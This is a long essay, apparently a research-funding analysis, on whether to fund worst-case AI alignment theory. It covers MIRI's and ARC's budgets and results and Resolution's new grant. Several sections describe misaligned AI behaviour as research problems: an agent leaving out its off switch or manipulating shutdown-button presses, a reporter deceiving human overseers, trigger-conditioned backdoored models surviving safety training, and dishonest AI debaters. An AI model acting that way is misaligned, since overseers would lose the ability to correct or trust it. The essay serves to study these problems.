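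- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

Only the economists' project is clearly theory. The Stanford project tests a theoretical idea at scale, and LawZero is building something. None of the three is about proving that a method would hold against a capable AI with bad goals. The institute picked them to show the range of the portfolio, so we can't infer the proportions across all 60 from them, but the fund's £27 million is not all for theory. Perhaps half of it goes to theory in a broad sense, and much less to worst-case theory.

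The talent objection depends more on who receives the money. Bergemann and Morris hold chairs in economics, and without the grant they would presumably do more economics. University researchers are also less able to do prosaic alignment work, which often requires computing power or access to models that they seldom have and don't need for proving theorems. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models.

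Recruits from outside the field still take up some of its researchers' time. The UK AI Security Institute offers its grantees discussions with an expert researcher who has a background in alignment and could be doing other work. Newcomers may also be less useful than their reputations suggest. In Braun's discussion, one participant doubted that good research taste in another field implies much taste in alignment. If that doubt is right, the case for hiring newcomers as a hedge is weaker, but prosaic alignment also loses little when they work on theory instead.

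### What ten theorists cost

Suppose a funder supports ten theorists, and a fraction f of them would otherwise do prosaic work. The rest would take jobs that don't affect alignment, such as pure mathematics or finance. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance of a hard world. Each theorist raises the chance of success in a hard world by 0.1 percentage points, and each one who switched to prosaic work would raise it in an easy world by 0.05 points. These figures are invented, and they make a theorist twice as useful in a hard world as a prosaic researcher is in an easy one, which could be true if theory is neglected.

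The ten theorists reduce the overall risk by 10 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2 points, regardless of what they would otherwise have done. The field loses 10 × f × 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.4 × f, points of prosaic progress.

| f | Researchers lost to prosaic work | Risk reduction gained (points) | Risk reduction lost (points) | Net (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | +0.12 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | +0.04 |
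| 0.5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.32 | −0.12 |

The cost of the hedge quadruples as f goes from 0.2 to 0.8, and above 0.5 the funder would do better to close the programme. If t and e now stand for what one researcher adds in the hard and easy worlds, the break-even point is

f = (q × t) / ((1 − q) × e).

When the right-hand side is greater than 1, the objection fails even if every theorist would otherwise do prosaic work. The answer depends heavily on q, the chance of a hard world. With the same ten theorists, the break-even value of f is 0.22 if q is 10 percent and 0.86 if q is 30 percent. Much of the disagreement about talent therefore comes from disagreement about how likely prosaic methods are to fail.

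There is little evidence on the value of f. MATS asked the 63 scholars in one of its programmes what they might have done otherwise, and allowed more than one answer. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 24 percent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21 percent mentioned a job at a technology company outside alignment. Most of these scholars were not theorists, and independent alignment research could itself be theory, but the answers suggest that many people who enter the field through a training programme had real alternatives outside it. Among theorists, f is probably close to 1 for someone who left a safety team at an AI company and close to 0 for a professor of economics.

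The objection can still hold at a low f if the few people theory takes from prosaic work are exceptional. At f = 0.2, theory takes two researchers from prosaic work. If one of them would have achieved as much there as five ordinary researchers, the loss rises from 0.08 to 0.24 points and the hedge is no longer worth it. But if the same person is also worth five ordinary theorists, the gain rises to 0.28 points and the hedge is worth it again. So the critic has to show not only that theory attracts very able people, but also that they are better suited to prosaic work than to theory or that theory has nothing useful for them to do.

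Replacement strengthens the case for the hedge. If an AI company loses a researcher to ARC, it will usually hire someone else, and with so many applicants the new person may be nearly as good. If replacements are three-quarters as productive, the loss at f = 0.8 falls from 0.32 points to 0.08, and the ten theorists are clearly worthwhile. That productivity is plausible for junior posts but much less so for the 10 or 20 most sought-after people.

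Supervision adds to the loss by taking up experts' time. If ten outsiders each need a tenth of an alignment expert's time, they use one full expert, a loss of 0.04 points. That is the same as raising f by 0.1. This doesn't change the conclusion for a programme full of economists and mathematicians, but it means recruiting them still causes some loss.

### Draining talent and being too small to matter

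Critics of theory sometimes argue both that it takes valuable people from the rest of the field and that it is too small to help. These claims can both be true, but a small group takes few people from other work. Moving all 12 of the theorists McAleese counts would increase the rest of the technical field by 2 percent, from 592 people to 604. McAleese estimates that the number of technical researchers grows by 21 percent a year, which adds 12 people about every five weeks.

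Moving the 12 theorists to prosaic work would bring a small gain. Suppose that doubling prosaic effort raises the chance of success in an easy world by 10 points, and that returns are logarithmic. Adding 2 percent to that effort then raises the chance by about 0.3 points in the easy world, or 0.23 points overall if the chance of an easy world is 80 percent. To do more good by staying in theory, the 12 would together have to raise the chance of success in a hard world by about 1.2 points. Christiano estimates that ARC might cut overall takeover risk by 0.4 points over the next few years, which would be enough even if agent foundations contributed nothing. A sceptic who halved that estimate and gave the other theorists no credit would put the benefit of theory at 0.2 points, slightly less than the gain from moving them.

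A critic can make both claims consistently by arguing that theory needs a critical mass of researchers. If 12 people are too few, they contribute nothing in a hard world, and even a loss of 0.23 points matters. The critic should then want theory to be either much larger or shut down, and the talent objection counts against making it larger. If theory grew from 12 people to 120 and half of the 108 recruits (f = 0.5) would otherwise have done prosaic work, the rest of the field would lose 54 people, or 9 percent of its researchers. It would lose about 4 percent at f = 0.2 and about 15 percent at f = 0.8.

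Scarcity of talent is therefore a weak reason to cut the few existing theory posts, unless some of the field's very best people hold them. It is a much better reason to recruit carefully for a large programme. A funder could avoid most of the loss by hiring mathematicians and computer scientists who would never have worked on prosaic alignment, or by relying on AI systems for more of the mathematics. Hiring mainly from AI companies' safety teams would bring in experience but cause a much greater loss, because the main plan depends most on those people.

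## What did a decade of small theory budgets produce?

MIRI and ARC are the best-documented examples of worst-case theory done on a small budget. They produced some respected mathematics and clear statements of several hard problems, but no method that a developer could use to align a powerful AI. This could be because their budgets were too small, or because nobody can solve alignment this way, in which case bigger budgets would have wasted more money.

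### MIRI's budgets and staff

MIRI turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Open Philanthropy put MIRI's expenses at $1.65 million in 2015 and expected $1.8–2 million for 2016. MIRI (2024) reported in an end-of-year update that its annual expenses from 2019 to 2023 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020.

| Year | Spending ($ million) | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 1.65 | Agent foundations |
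| 2016 | 1.8–2.0 (projected) | Agent foundations |
| 2018 | about 2.5 (inferred) | New research directions |
| 2019 | 5.4–7.7 | New research directions |
| 2020 | 7.7 | New research directions |
| 2021 | 5.4–7.7 | Search for better plans |
| 2022 | 5.4 | Search for better plans |
| 2023 | 5.4–7.7 | Policy and communication |
| 2024 | 5.6 (projected) | Policy and communication |

The 2018 figure is a rough inference from the 2017 grant of $1.25 million a year, which Open Philanthropy intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

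MIRI's research team was always small. In 2016 its director expected a budget of $3–4 million to pay for nine core researchers and four to eight people in supporting roles. McAleese's later headcount listed 10 technical researchers at MIRI before that work ended in 2024.

Agent foundations was MIRI's main work only while its budget was about $2 million a year. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) describes its research from 2017 to 2020 as "engineering-heavy". That research was also meant for a world where alignment is hard, but it was not mainly mathematical, so most of MIRI's money over the decade did not go to agent foundations.

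### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known theorem is about how to be uncertain about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so anything provable must have a probability of 1. No real computer can meet that standard. A program that hasn't yet calculated a distant digit of π should be able to give each possible digit a probability of 10 percent, even though the answer is fixed.

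In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI imagined a market in mathematical statements. Each day a computer sets prices between $0 and $1 for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true, while another program keeps proving theorems. The traders are programs that run reasonably fast and can buy or sell at those prices. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss.

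Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for "this digit is a 7" over a long series of distant digits. A trader can sell a share in each statement for 30 cents and pay out $1 about one time in ten, gaining 20 cents per share on average. That profit would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must bring its prices close to 10 cents well before anyone has calculated the digits, unless some fast program can find a pattern in them.

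Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run such a market. Their algorithm combines all the possible traders into one, giving each a limited budget, and then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Many sensible properties follow from this condition. For example, the prices eventually obey the laws of logic and probability.

The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, with no limit on how long the prices may be badly wrong. MIRI wanted to understand how an ideal reasoner would think about itself and its successors, which might help people predict a very capable AI. Logical induction defines one part of good reasoning but doesn't provide a way to give an AI a particular goal.

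This was also one of the five results behind Open Philanthropy's unflattering 2016 review of MIRI. MIRI had not yet written the result up and asked for confidentiality, so no outside academic reviewed it. Only Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano reviewed it, after MIRI presented it to them in person. Open Philanthropy therefore formed its low opinion of MIRI's output before most of the reviewers had seen what many people now consider MIRI's best work.

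### The off switch

MIRI's other main result from this period was negative. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong tried and failed to specify an agent that does its task, shuts down if someone presses a button, and neither prevents nor causes the press. The agent also had to build the same behaviour into any new machine it made.

Fixed rewards for shutting down don't work, because the agent will prefer either the task or the button. A better idea is to compensate the agent for being shut down. Let E be the value it expects from its task if nobody presses the button, and let p be the chance that somebody does. If the agent always receives enough compensation to bring its score after a press up to E, its overall expected score is

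(1 − p) × E + p × E = E.

The chance of a press drops out, so the agent has no reason to change it. But the agent now cares only about raising E, which causes new problems.

Suppose the task is worth 10, and the agent can save 0.1 by leaving the off switch out of a machine it is building. The agent leaves it out because doing so raises E to 10.1, and it has no reason to give up even a little value to keep shutdown possible. It does this without trying to avoid shutdown.

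The agent may also manipulate what it can infer from whether the button is pressed. Suppose the task has an even chance of being worth 20 or nothing, so E is 10. If the agent arranges for someone to press the button whenever the task is going to fail, the absence of a press means success, and E rises to 20. The agent's score doubles even though the task goes no better. Basing the compensation on what would have happened without that press prevents this, but the agent still scores 0.1 more by leaving out the switch.

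Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements, but they did not prove that a solution is impossible. The paper is still useful to anyone who thinks an off switch is easy to specify, because it explains why several obvious designs fail. More than ten years later, the Corrigibility Research Fund is still paying people to look for a design that works.

### Why MIRI gave up on its main research

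In 2017 MIRI began looking for a way to build advanced AI without relying on gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by making many small adjustments. It hoped that a system built on different foundations would be easier to understand and align. MIRI kept most of this work private by default.

Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. The two stopped partly because they thought the work was moving too slowly to be ready before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

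The statement covers only the directions that began in 2017, though people often take it as a verdict on all of MIRI's theory. MIRI was still publishing mathematical work on agency at the time. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames model an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoners whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one.

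The larger change came in 2023, when MIRI moved its main effort to policy and public communication. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a long time. GPT-4 was more capable than some of its staff had expected, and the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted.

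MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a note to the strategy update. She argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and she wanted more empirical researchers as well as theory that could support safety standards.

MIRI stopped for reasons other than a lack of money. It had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019, and at the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It also did not try to expand the agent foundations team in 2021 and 2022, even though Soares had declared a different project a failure.

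### A funder that doubted the research

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI are the clearest documented case of a funder backing theory that it doubted.

| Award | General support | Open Philanthropy's stated view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Strong reservations about the research |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | Still sceptical, but a better case for a small chance of great value |
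| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | Much the same pros and cons |
| 2020 | $7.70 million over two years | Much the same pros and cons |

These grants add up to $14.6 million, and a separate $150,000 paid for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work. The grant periods overlapped, so annual support rose faster than the separate awards suggest. When it announced the last grant, MIRI (2020) said it would receive $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy for two years, about 60 percent of its expected budget. This annual amount was nearly nine times what it received in the first year.

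In 2016, Open Philanthropy had reservations about MIRI beyond the quality of its papers. It thought that MIRI's staff had too little practical experience of machine learning, and that their undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment. But contrary to the usual complaint about talent, it thought that MIRI would generally not draw researchers away from places where they could do more good.

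Open Philanthropy set its first grant to MIRI at $500,000 largely to signal its attitude to the organisation, not because of what it would cost to solve the problem. It felt that someone could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. By 2019 a committee was setting the amounts. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), the final figure came from the members' combined judgements. This is a reasonable way to divide money among uncertain projects, but it does not ensure that a programme reaches critical mass.

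The main new evidence Open Philanthropy cited for MIRI's research was the favourable review of logical induction in 2017. Funding then more than tripled, while MIRI put most of its effort into a different, mostly private programme. The largest grant came in April 2020, eight months before Soares wrote that this programme had largely failed. This history shows that a funder can support MIRI generously for years without learning much about whether agent foundations would benefit from more money. The programme's failure doesn't show that the grants were foolish, because Open Philanthropy had always treated MIRI as a long shot.

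### ARC and eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano founded ARC in 2021, and for several years it had less money than MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave it $265,000 in March 2022 and a two-year grant of $1.25 million that November. The two grants total about a tenth of what MIRI received from the same funder, and some of the money may have gone to the evaluations team that later became METR. ARC also received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. ARC promised in *Funding from FTX* (2022) to return all of it to the exchange's customers or creditors, and said that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. McAleese counted only four theorists at ARC in 2025.

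ARC's first major report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People can see the vault only through cameras, which a thief might tamper with. The AI may know the diamond is gone, so ARC wants to train a second program, called a reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions about the diamond.

People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter could get a perfect score on those cases either by translating what the AI knows or by reporting what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two kinds of reporter give different answers only when something has fooled the people, so more examples of the same kind can't separate them. ARC proposed several ways to favour the honest reporter, such as penalising complicated or slow programs, and for each, described a case where it might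 fail.

The adversarial standard was most useful here, because it turned a vague worry about dishonest AI into a problem that had a clear test and that other people could try to solve. ARC did not have a solution, though, and moved on to a more basic question about what it means to explain a network's behaviour.

### Heuristic arguments

A heuristic argument, in ARC's sense, is an estimate that assumes things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, a number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If n and n + 2 are unrelated in this respect, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln n)², which implies infinitely many such pairs.

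The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes n and n + 1, which is wrong because one of the two numbers is always even. The estimate was reasonable until somebody noticed that. ARC wants a general procedure for making such estimates about neural networks and revising them when someone points out a fact like this.

In the vault, this could expose tampering. Suppose an explanation of the AI's normal behaviour traces its prediction of a diamond on camera to a real diamond being there. If the same prediction later has another cause, an automatic check could raise an alarm without labelled examples of theft. However, in a 2026 account of the agenda, an ARC researcher says that nobody has managed to turn this hope into a precise conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold. The original problem therefore remains unsolved five years later, and ARC is not working on it directly.

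### ARC's results in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 ARC adopted the narrower goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling can. Averaging the outputs from N random inputs gives an estimate whose mean squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. If the output is 0 or 1 with about equal probability, 10,000 inputs give a typical error of 0.005, which is small enough to tell an average of 0.49 from 0.50.

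ARC conjectures that for every kind of network, some algorithm can match this accuracy in about the same time by reasoning from the network's structure. The algorithm must not assume that untried inputs resemble the ones it has tried, because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that people try.

ARC first found such algorithms for some purely mathematical problems. One is to estimate how much of space lies on the chosen side of each of a set of random planes, and another is to estimate how often a random logical formula is true. These problems are far from alignment, but they gave ARC methods it could use on networks.

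*Competing with sampling* also reported a method for networks with random weights. It starts from a description of the inputs and calculates summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, layer by layer. Keeping more of these statistics gives a better estimate but takes longer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) showed, in theory and in experiments, that the method is substantially more efficient than sampling when the network is wide. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network of stacked layers.) The UK's Alignment Project helped pay for this work.

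It is a real advance, and ARC set the standard for success before meeting it. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, including how to deceive. Trained networks are much harder. By late 2025 ARC had substantial but incomplete results for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, a set of tiny trained networks, would be a huge milestone.

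Some earlier evidence comes from language models. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, an ARC researcher described attempts to estimate how often small language models produce a rare output. Methods that used the models' internals beat naive sampling. ARC then went back to simpler networks to develop the theory.

ARC also has to find the explanations it plans to use. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* questions whether this is feasible. A reply in the comments says that similar objections might once have been raised to neural networks, for instance by asking how training could determine when to replace separate facts about falling apples and pears with a general theory. Training does this anyway, so a search for explanations might also succeed. The analogy makes the idea more plausible but doesn't show how to carry out the search.

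### Did prosaic researchers use any of it?

AI developers show little sign of using logical induction, MIRI's work on shutdown or ARC's estimators to train their models. The concepts have spread more widely than the mathematics. One MIRI employee, commenting on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also thought that a later research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This is an insider's opinion, given without examples.

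Conceptual work on deceptive alignment, for example, gave prosaic researchers something to test for, though it didn't supply a solution. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) introduced the term, a near-synonym of scheming. Its lead author, Evan Hubinger, later worked at MIRI, and Garrabrant was a co-author. In 2024 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, led experiments in which researchers trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger was present. They found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour.

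MIRI also funded work closer to prosaic alignment than to agent foundations. Hubinger's biggest project there in 2020 compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI and tried to explain the main prosaic approaches in one place.

Developers who are happy with prosaic methods have little reason to adopt a hedge now, so low uptake is weaker evidence against theory than it might seem. But in a crisis they would need a method they could adopt, and neither MIRI nor ARC has produced one yet.

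### Too little money, or the wrong problem?

The record is less informative than a decade of work suggests, because failure was likely even if the problem is solvable. MIRI spent roughly $40–50 million from 2015 to 2023, much of it on other things. Under the earlier illustration, in which a solution costs between $10 million and $10 billion, even the full $50 million would have only a 23 percent chance of success.

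Few people have worked on the problem, too. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the problem is solvable by theory, and that if it is, each independent attempt has a 5 percent chance of success. Fifteen independent failures would lower the chance that it is solvable to 32 percent. If those 15 people made only three independent attempts between them, the chance would fall only to 46 percent.

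MIRI's spending more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2020. If it had simply been below critical mass before, its output per researcher should have improved as it grew. Nobody outside MIRI can properly check whether it did, because MIRI changed its research programme as it expanded and then kept most of the results private. Open Philanthropy's published reasons for its later grants don't include another review like the one in 2016.

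MIRI had money in reserve, but its leaders did not see a way to use it to make faster progress. This counts against the simplest version of the funding complaint. Their explanation is consistent with a shortage of suitable people, and also with a problem that people could solve in 50 years but not in ten. In either case, a larger grant in 2020 would probably have achieved little.

An ARC researcher wrote that the organization's progress in 2025 was the fastest since at least 2022, and credited most of it to a more specific goal rather than to more staff or money. ARC may therefore have needed a more specific goal more than extra funding. But this is the judgement of someone inside ARC, and quick progress on random networks may not lead to progress on trained ones.

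Mathematics could provide some evidence that theory can't work. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide its workings this way, no practical method could reliably find a hidden goal in the finished network. ARC's answer is to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears. A proof that this must also fail would be much stronger evidence that the problem is intractable than another ten years of slow work.

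A better test of critical mass would keep the research question fixed while the group grew. If five people solve one problem a year and 20 people solve ten, five was probably too few. If 20 people solve four, size makes no difference to each person's output. If they still solve only one, either the problem is too hard for extra people to help or the new recruits are not suited to it. The problems should be chosen in advance as steps towards a usable method, because a larger group can always produce more papers.

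ARC could come close to running this test. Christiano expects it to grow rapidly, and its researchers think they could hand parts of the work on estimators to academics who understand other kinds of network or computation. ARC has also launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random networks. If outsiders make quick progress there, a shortage of people was probably holding back that part of the agenda. The harder part is finding structure in trained networks. According to the 2026 account of the agenda, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and continued failure on simple ones would be a serious warning.

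AI will make the results harder to interpret. ARC's researchers already use it extensively and plan to automate more of their work, so output per person could rise even if extra staff contribute nothing. Comparing groups of different sizes in the same year, with similar access to AI, would partly solve this, and Resolution's much larger budget may make that possible. Christiano also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

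## Can more money buy a theory programme large enough to matter?

Coefficient Giving has begun to test this with a $160 million grant to Resolution, promised in July 2026, a month after Resolution launched under the name Sequent. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it the funder's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety, the news site Pirate Wires (2026) reported. The grant is three to four times what MIRI spent on all its work from 2015 to 2023.

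The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Resolution reports that only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. It had originally hoped to raise $100–150 million, so the full $160 million would slightly exceed its goal. Neither stated condition for the extra money concerns research results. Coefficient Giving will learn fairly soon whether a theory organisation can grow quickly, but may take much longer to learn whether growth helps.

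### Why Resolution wants to be large

Resolution gives several reasons for putting many researchers in one organisation. No existing theory non-profit has changed how developers train their most capable models, and Resolution argues that doing so within two or three years would take more engineering than a small group can manage. Separate groups also exchange ideas slowly. If they compare notes every six months and superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) arrives in three years, they get six chances to build on each other's work, while colleagues who talk weekly get about 150.

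Security requirements also favour large organisations. AI companies may keep their strongest models from wide release for long periods and may refuse to share them with outsiders who can't protect them. A large organisation can pay for that protection once and use it for every line of research.

Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by around mid-2028. McAleese counted only 12 theorists in the field in 2025, or 20 including Timaeus, but many of Resolution's recruits will be engineers and experimenters. A handful of research directors will choose their own teams and what to work on, which Resolution hopes will preserve the focus of a small group.

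As a rough estimate, suppose each person costs $500,000 a year including overheads, and the staff averages 40 people over the first two years and 60 in the third. That comes to 140 person-years, or $70 million, which would leave $38 million of the base grant for computing and everything else, or $90 million with the conditional money. Resolution wants to use the computing for AI systems that help with reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments, and doesn't plan any large training runs. It will also pass on a small part of the base grant to outside researchers and to shared infrastructure for the field.

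The earlier illustration, in which a solution costs between $10 million and $10 billion, gives a sense of how much protection the grant might provide. Suppose the field had already spent $100 million without success, and there is a 20 percent chance that only theory can prevent catastrophe. Spending another $160 million on worst-case theory would have about a 21 percent chance of producing a solution, so it would reduce the overall risk by about 4 percentage points. If only half the grant went to worst-case theory, the reduction would be about 2.6 points. With a 50 percent chance that the solution arrives in time and a 60 percent chance that developers adopt it, these reductions fall to about 1.2 and 0.8 points.

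If the minimum effective budget is $500 million, however, a total of $260 million achieves nothing by itself. Resolution is preparing to raise at least $1 billion, ten times its original target, if it can show that many investigations can run in parallel. That would bring the field's total near $1.36 billion, the budget that offers the best value under this higher minimum. On those assumptions, the July grant is worthwhile mainly because it might lead to the larger sum.

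Resolution admits it knows of no single approach that is highly likely to work, so it plans to pursue several. Five independent approaches with a 10 percent chance each would give a 41 percent chance of at least one success. But Resolution is relying on AI to speed up all of its research, so the approaches could fail together. Suppose the AI speedup has a 50 percent chance of working, and each approach has a 20 percent chance of success if it does and none if it doesn't. Each approach still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 34 percent.

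Dividing the grant equally among five approaches would also leave each with only $32 million, which may be too little if each needs a minimum amount of funding to make progress. Resolution hopes that partial successes will fill each other's gaps. Work on heuristic arguments, for example, keeps producing conjectures in complexity theory that specialists in other areas of the field might be able to settle.

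### The Yudkowsky–Irving debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI doubts that any organisation like Resolution can succeed. In August 2026 he debated Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an alignment theory conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky expected the alignment of superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions and anything close to them, and that Irving indicated strong disagreement. They also discussed how Resolution's research could make AI safer and, in depth, scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones.

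Irving had explained the theory of impact in a June interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Nobody can experiment on superintelligence yet, so researchers need a substitute, and AI companies use their newest models. Resolution wants to add small experiments that reproduce problems expected later, and mathematical models of what a superintelligent system might do. When it finds an obstacle, it would show the companies which training algorithms fail because of it and which don't. The companies would then have to make the better algorithm work at full scale.

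One obstacle emerged in experiments at OpenAI, where Beth Barnes had pairs of people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the context. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules but could not fix one. A dishonest debater could give a long, plausible argument with a mistake that neither side could locate, then insist that an honest opponent would have found any real mistake. Two very capable AIs could end up in the same position. The problem is easy to describe mathematically, but Irving says there is still no good solution.

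That example supports Irving's view that cheap research can expose a fault before it matters. It also shows that researchers can identify an obstacle and still be far from a working method, and companies can switch to a better algorithm only if somebody has found one.

In the same interview, Irving said that the right time to slow AI development had already come, and that he knew of no strong argument that the companies' mixture of methods would be enough. He and Yudkowsky seem to disagree mainly about whether a well-funded research group could still change the outcome. MIRI and ARC were never as large as Resolution hopes to be, so their record can't show who is right.

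Yudkowsky also co-wrote *The Problem*, in which Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. They look to governments to prevent it. On this view, $160 million is far too little, and even $16 billion might not be enough, because society lacks capable institutions as well as money. A funder who agrees should probably pay for efforts to halt AI development.

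Resolution could still help with those efforts. It plans to look for evidence that alignment is hard as well as for solutions, and it is staying outside the AI companies partly because it may need to raise the alarm. A convincing demonstration that the leading methods fail could help persuade governments to act, and it might cost much less than developing a method that works.

Time could be a tighter limit than money. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. Resolution would still be hiring then. Christiano also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will work out the answer themselves.

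### Finding people who can judge and use the money

Money may soon be easier to find than good ways to spend it. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. One thousandth of that, about $40 million, would match all the mathematical grants that Nadeau counted. The projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and Anthropic has now listed.

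Funders still have to choose what to support, and perhaps only a few dozen people can judge the most ambitious proposals. Hiring more grantmakers doesn't fully solve this. When Open Philanthropy was short of grantmakers, Favaloro set up a new team and started by hiring junior staff. These hires could process more applications, but a junior grantmaker is unlikely to know whether a new idea about corrigibility is promising. Part of the shortage may come from not asking the people who can judge proposals. One participant in Braun's discussion said that top interpretability researchers receive far fewer questions about proposals than they could handle, and guessed that other subfields were similar.

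Very large grants reduce the number of judgements a funder has to make. Giving away $160 million in grants of $500,000 would take 320 decisions, whereas Resolution's grant took one. Irving's record presumably made that decision easier, since he had worked on early RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind and then been chief scientist at AISI. But Coefficient Giving has largely left the choice of which research to pursue to Irving and the research directors, so their mistakes could now affect a large part of the field's theory budget.

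There are also too few projects ready to take the money. Coefficient Giving is now advertising for founders of ambitious safety initiatives through its *Project Tailwind*. Resolution agrees that a shortage of experienced researchers to join founding teams is holding back funding, and concedes that its own recruiting of the same people may make the shortage worse.

Two other new institutes might bring in people from outside the field. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman co-founded, will begin its first full research semester in January 2027. According to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, it will run seminars and working groups like a university mathematics department and teach newcomers the existing theory. The teaching may take a while. In a discussion about funding young researchers, one commenter thought most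 people who study existing agent foundations research miss many of its deeper lessons.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) launched in August 2026 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. It accepts public donations, but its budget is unclear.

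RESI takes modern cryptography as its model. Early codes were improvised, and people repeatedly broke and patched them. Researchers later defined security exactly and invented methods, such as public-key encryption, that meet the definition under stated assumptions. RESI aims to define AI safety just as exactly and to determine whether guarantees for separate components still hold when developers combine the components.

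RESI argues that it doesn't need an all-or-nothing breakthrough, because definitions and proofs of impossibility can inform current systems along the way. If so, it could be useful at a much smaller size than an organisation that has to deliver a complete method. The comparison with cryptography gives reason for optimism about what good definitions can do, but it doesn't show that safety has a definition as useful as those for encryption. RESI's emphasis on cryptographers, economists and lawyers should limit how many people it takes from prosaic alignment, though Kalai's move shows that it will take some.

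A large programme also needs funding that lasts, and much of the money for AI safety comes from people whose wealth depends on AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely AI companies are to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported a 10 percent estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supports two of the field's main funders, are heavily exposed to such a fall.

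Another comment suggested that this might be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less in that world. The argument is weaker for theory than for most safety work, because a crash would probably slow AI down and give theorists the extra years they need, while taking away the money to employ them. Resolution currently has only one funder, so it would be wise to keep a few years' salaries in reserve.

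### Does AI labour lower critical mass?

A theory programme may need fewer people if AI can do much of the mathematics. When it launched, Resolution cited two signs that automated alignment research may now be possible. Coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025, so they could run experiments, and frontier models had begun to make progress in mathematical research. Its main example of this progress was the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture about points in a plane.

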